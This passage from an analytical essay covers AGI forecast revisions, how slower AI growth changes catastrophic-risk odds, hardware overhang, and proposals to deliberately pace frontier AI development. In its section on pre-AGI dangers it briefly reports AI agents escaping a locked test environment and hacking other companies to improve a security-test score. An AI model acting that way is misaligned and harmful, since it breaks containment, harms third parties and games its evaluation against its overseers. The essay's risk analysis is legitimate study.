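| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland changed his date five times, and every change made it earlier. If a forecaster has taken all the evidence into account, the next change should be about equally likely to go either way, so five in a row would go the same way only about one time in 16. He was probably reacting too little to each surprise. Both men then moved their dates later during 2025, partly because of corrections to their model, and earlier again in 2026.

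Some newspapers treated the move to later dates as an admission that the group's scenario *AI 2027* had failed, partly because they confused two kinds of date. *AI 2027* used the year its writers thought AGI was most likely to arrive, but the newspapers compared it with later forecasts of the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's 50% date was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

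The group's forecasts come from a detailed mathematical model, but many of the inputs are based on judgement. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change makes the forecast date earlier even if the measured trend stays the same.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues think METR's study of Anthropic implies a speedup of that size. When they kept only the model's runs that matched this figure, it predicted the superhuman researcher would arrive in February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

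Several of these methods start from the same few months of data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. Selecting the runs that fit also leaves the model's structure unchanged, and that structure may well be wrong, given how little probability the model assigned to recent events. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion about it.

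## What does each view imply for catastrophic risk?

Forecasts for AGI range from the next couple of years to never, so they imply very different amounts of time to prepare for its dangers. Slower progress lowers the chance of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic started with AI's help or a permanent loss of human control over AI, in any one year. It lowers the total risk much less unless people use the extra time well, and it can't delay dangerous abilities that AI already has.

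### The time-to-adapt argument

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that limits on growth reduce catastrophic risk by giving society time to adapt. Its main concern is a feedback loop that produces superintelligent AI before anyone can respond. It argues that any one limit on growth would be enough to prevent this.

Two of the post's five limits concern what AI could do with its intelligence. AI might produce good hypotheses quickly, but someone would still have to test them in the real world, which is slow and gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The world is also unpredictable, so even an AI a thousand times smarter than people would have to guess how an opponent would react, and its guesses would go out of date like a weather forecast. AI's power would therefore level off gradually, giving people time to change their laws and regulate its use.

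One limit is enough to end exponential growth eventually, but it might take effect only after AI has become very dangerous. The post's writer conceded in the comments that the limit on algorithms is the weakest of the five. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so huge efficiency gains must remain.

Slow testing and unpredictability also protect some targets much better than others. Designing a pathogen takes laboratory experiments, whereas breaking encryption mostly takes mathematics and code, which AI can check quickly without predicting what anyone will do. The post's ceiling for AI, a very intelligent person with all of human knowledge, is not very reassuring if developers can run a million copies. The post mentions other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, but describes superintelligence as a much larger and less controllable one.

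### Dangerous abilities that arrive before AGI

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. But they are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

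The US government's warnings were harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on 2 December. The same day, it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the attacks work but few attackers know how to carry them out.

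AI quickly got better at finding weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Just over four months later, the companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

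Extra time is valuable here because replacing encryption everywhere takes years. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was already moving to new algorithms. Green made an exception for AI that could break the new algorithms too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a new attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses announced in December are unrelated to this attack and don't affect the new standards.

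Slower growth would also give defenders a longer head start. Suppose a rival developer needs twice its present effective compute to find the same weaknesses. At the recent growth rate of about twelvefold a year, doubling takes a little over three months. It would take almost seven months if compute growth halves and algorithmic progress slows with it, and about fourteen months if spending stops growing.

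But a slowdown would not remove the dangerous capabilities AI systems already have. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Five days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

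Even a stall wouldn't stop such abilities from spreading. If the price of a given capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, an attack that costs $1 million in AI use today would cost $10,000 to $40,000 in two years. Prices would fall more slowly later in a stall, but by then far more people could afford the attack.

### How slower growth changes the odds

Nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to reach any particular dangerous ability. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold, such as enabling a small group to start a pandemic. The chance of crossing one in a given year is then

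1 − 0.9ˣ

where *x* is the number of tenfold increases that year. At twelvefold growth, *x* is about 1.08. Slower growth in compute makes *x* smaller, but it stays above zero as long as chips or algorithms keep improving.

The last column of the table assumes that people prepare, and that each year of preparation removes a fifth of the remaining danger.

| | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years | Chance ever, with preparation |
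|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 12-fold | 11% | 68% | 40% |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms keep their pace | 4.2-fold | 6% | 48% | 25% |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow with it | 3.5-fold | 6% | 43% | 22% |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms slow with it | 1.8-fold | 3% | 24% | 12% |

Without preparation, the chance of ever crossing a threshold would approach 100% in every row, because slower growth only postpones the same steps. A slower path to AGI is therefore much safer only if people use the extra time to prepare. A stall would lower the risk even without preparation, because it limits the number of steps. If progress stopped after three more tenfold increases, the total chance would be 27%.

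The date of the slowdown also matters. If it comes only around 2029, as Nesov expects, three more years at the recent pace would carry a 29% chance. If AI-run research instead doubled the pace, the yearly chance would rise to about 20%. The 10% in this example is invented, but for any small figure the yearly chance is roughly proportional to *x*.

### What a crash would leave behind

A market crash could slow progress for a while and then make a sudden advance possible. If investors and customers left, data centres would have chips they couldn't rent out. A developer that found a much better method could then scale it up without spending years building a data centre. Suppose it had been training on 1% of the available chips and could now rent 30%. Its training compute would grow 30-fold within months, instead of the roughly two and a half years this would take at fourfold annual growth. Safety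 researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

This effect, called a *hardware overhang*, seems to be rare in other technologies. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that most technologies are limited by research, so spare hardware wouldn't help them much. AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper even if developers pause.

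The best evidence for an overhang is the cheap fibre that the dot-com crash left behind. The idea that a better AI method would arrive in time to use the spare chips is conjecture. Most of today's chips would be gone about five years after companies stopped buying them, and low rents would attract other customers in the meantime. Rents for older chips were rising in 2026, so there was no glut then.

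A crash could also weaken work on safety. *What happens if we have another AI winter* cites Benjamin Todd's warning that many donors to AI safety have wealth that rises and falls with AI shares. Their donations could shrink just as the public started to see people who had warned about AI as alarmists. The essay therefore argues that safety advocates might not be able to make good use of the extra time.

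In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects something similar in government. He thinks the leading developers would survive a crash, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power. Advocates of safety rules would suffer more, because they won politicians' attention by pointing to rapid progress and huge investment. Politicians might then ignore the risks while AI kept improving.

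Leicht's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He says that soon after GPT-5's release, policymakers were asking what it meant that the model was a flop. The effect of a crash on competition is even less certain. Companies short of money might cut safety work and rush out products, or some might fail, leaving fewer companies that have to agree on limits. Leicht also expects a crash to make crackdowns on AI more popular, so it could lead to stricter rules, though not necessarily ones that reduce catastrophic risk.

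### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also choose to develop AI more slowly. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter on 28 July 2026. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

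In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz cites an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed the letter. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter was too soft. Soares doubts that the security measures and oversight it mentions could restrain self-improving AI.

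Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow down now so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

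The wait would keep the AI that does research slightly out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 60 to 90 days old has a horizon 57% to 69% as long as the newest model's. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The estimates are rough because they come from the AI Futures Project's model, which had assigned a low probability to the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

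Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. It will try a 14-day wait, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept it up. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

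Lifland thinks all of this is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because delay would postpone AI's benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

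Donald Trump worries that even tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic". That makes an early agreement look unlikely, although the two countries have since set up a hotline for AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to slow China. That argument fits a delay of a few months, but not the many years that Lifland wants.

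David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and start-ups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small models that businesses customise. His argument is a good reason to define frontier models narrowly, but a weak objection to the waiting period, which would apply only to models much more capable than existing ones.

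In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection because it would let the government block training and releases. But by early December Congress had passed no such law, so the companies were still setting their own pace.

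### Who controls a slowdown, and how it ends

Nobody controls an economic slowdown. It cuts safety research along with everything else, and it ends when investors return or a new method makes AI profitable again, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Its one advantage is that it needs no treaty or inspectors. A shortage of money restrains every company that depends on investors, in any country, but not a government willing to pay for AI itself.

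If people slow AI development deliberately, they can restrict the most dangerous work, let safety research continue, and keep the restrictions in place until developers meet a safety standard. But the slowdown lasts only as long as the participants cooperate. A rival could break the agreement, or a new government could abandon it.

Chips would also accumulate during a pause. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 20% during a 75-day wait and more than sixfold during a two-year pause. A long pause would need to end gradually to avoid a sudden jump. Lifland would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which could prevent such a jump if regulators raised the limit slowly.

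A deliberate slowdown can also be timed for when it is most useful. In his post on the letter, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who thinks a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that six extra months might now be decisive because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. Some preparation helps at any pace, including the work on resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. But if extra time helps most just before AI becomes very dangerous, a slowdown that starts whenever funding runs out could easily come too late.
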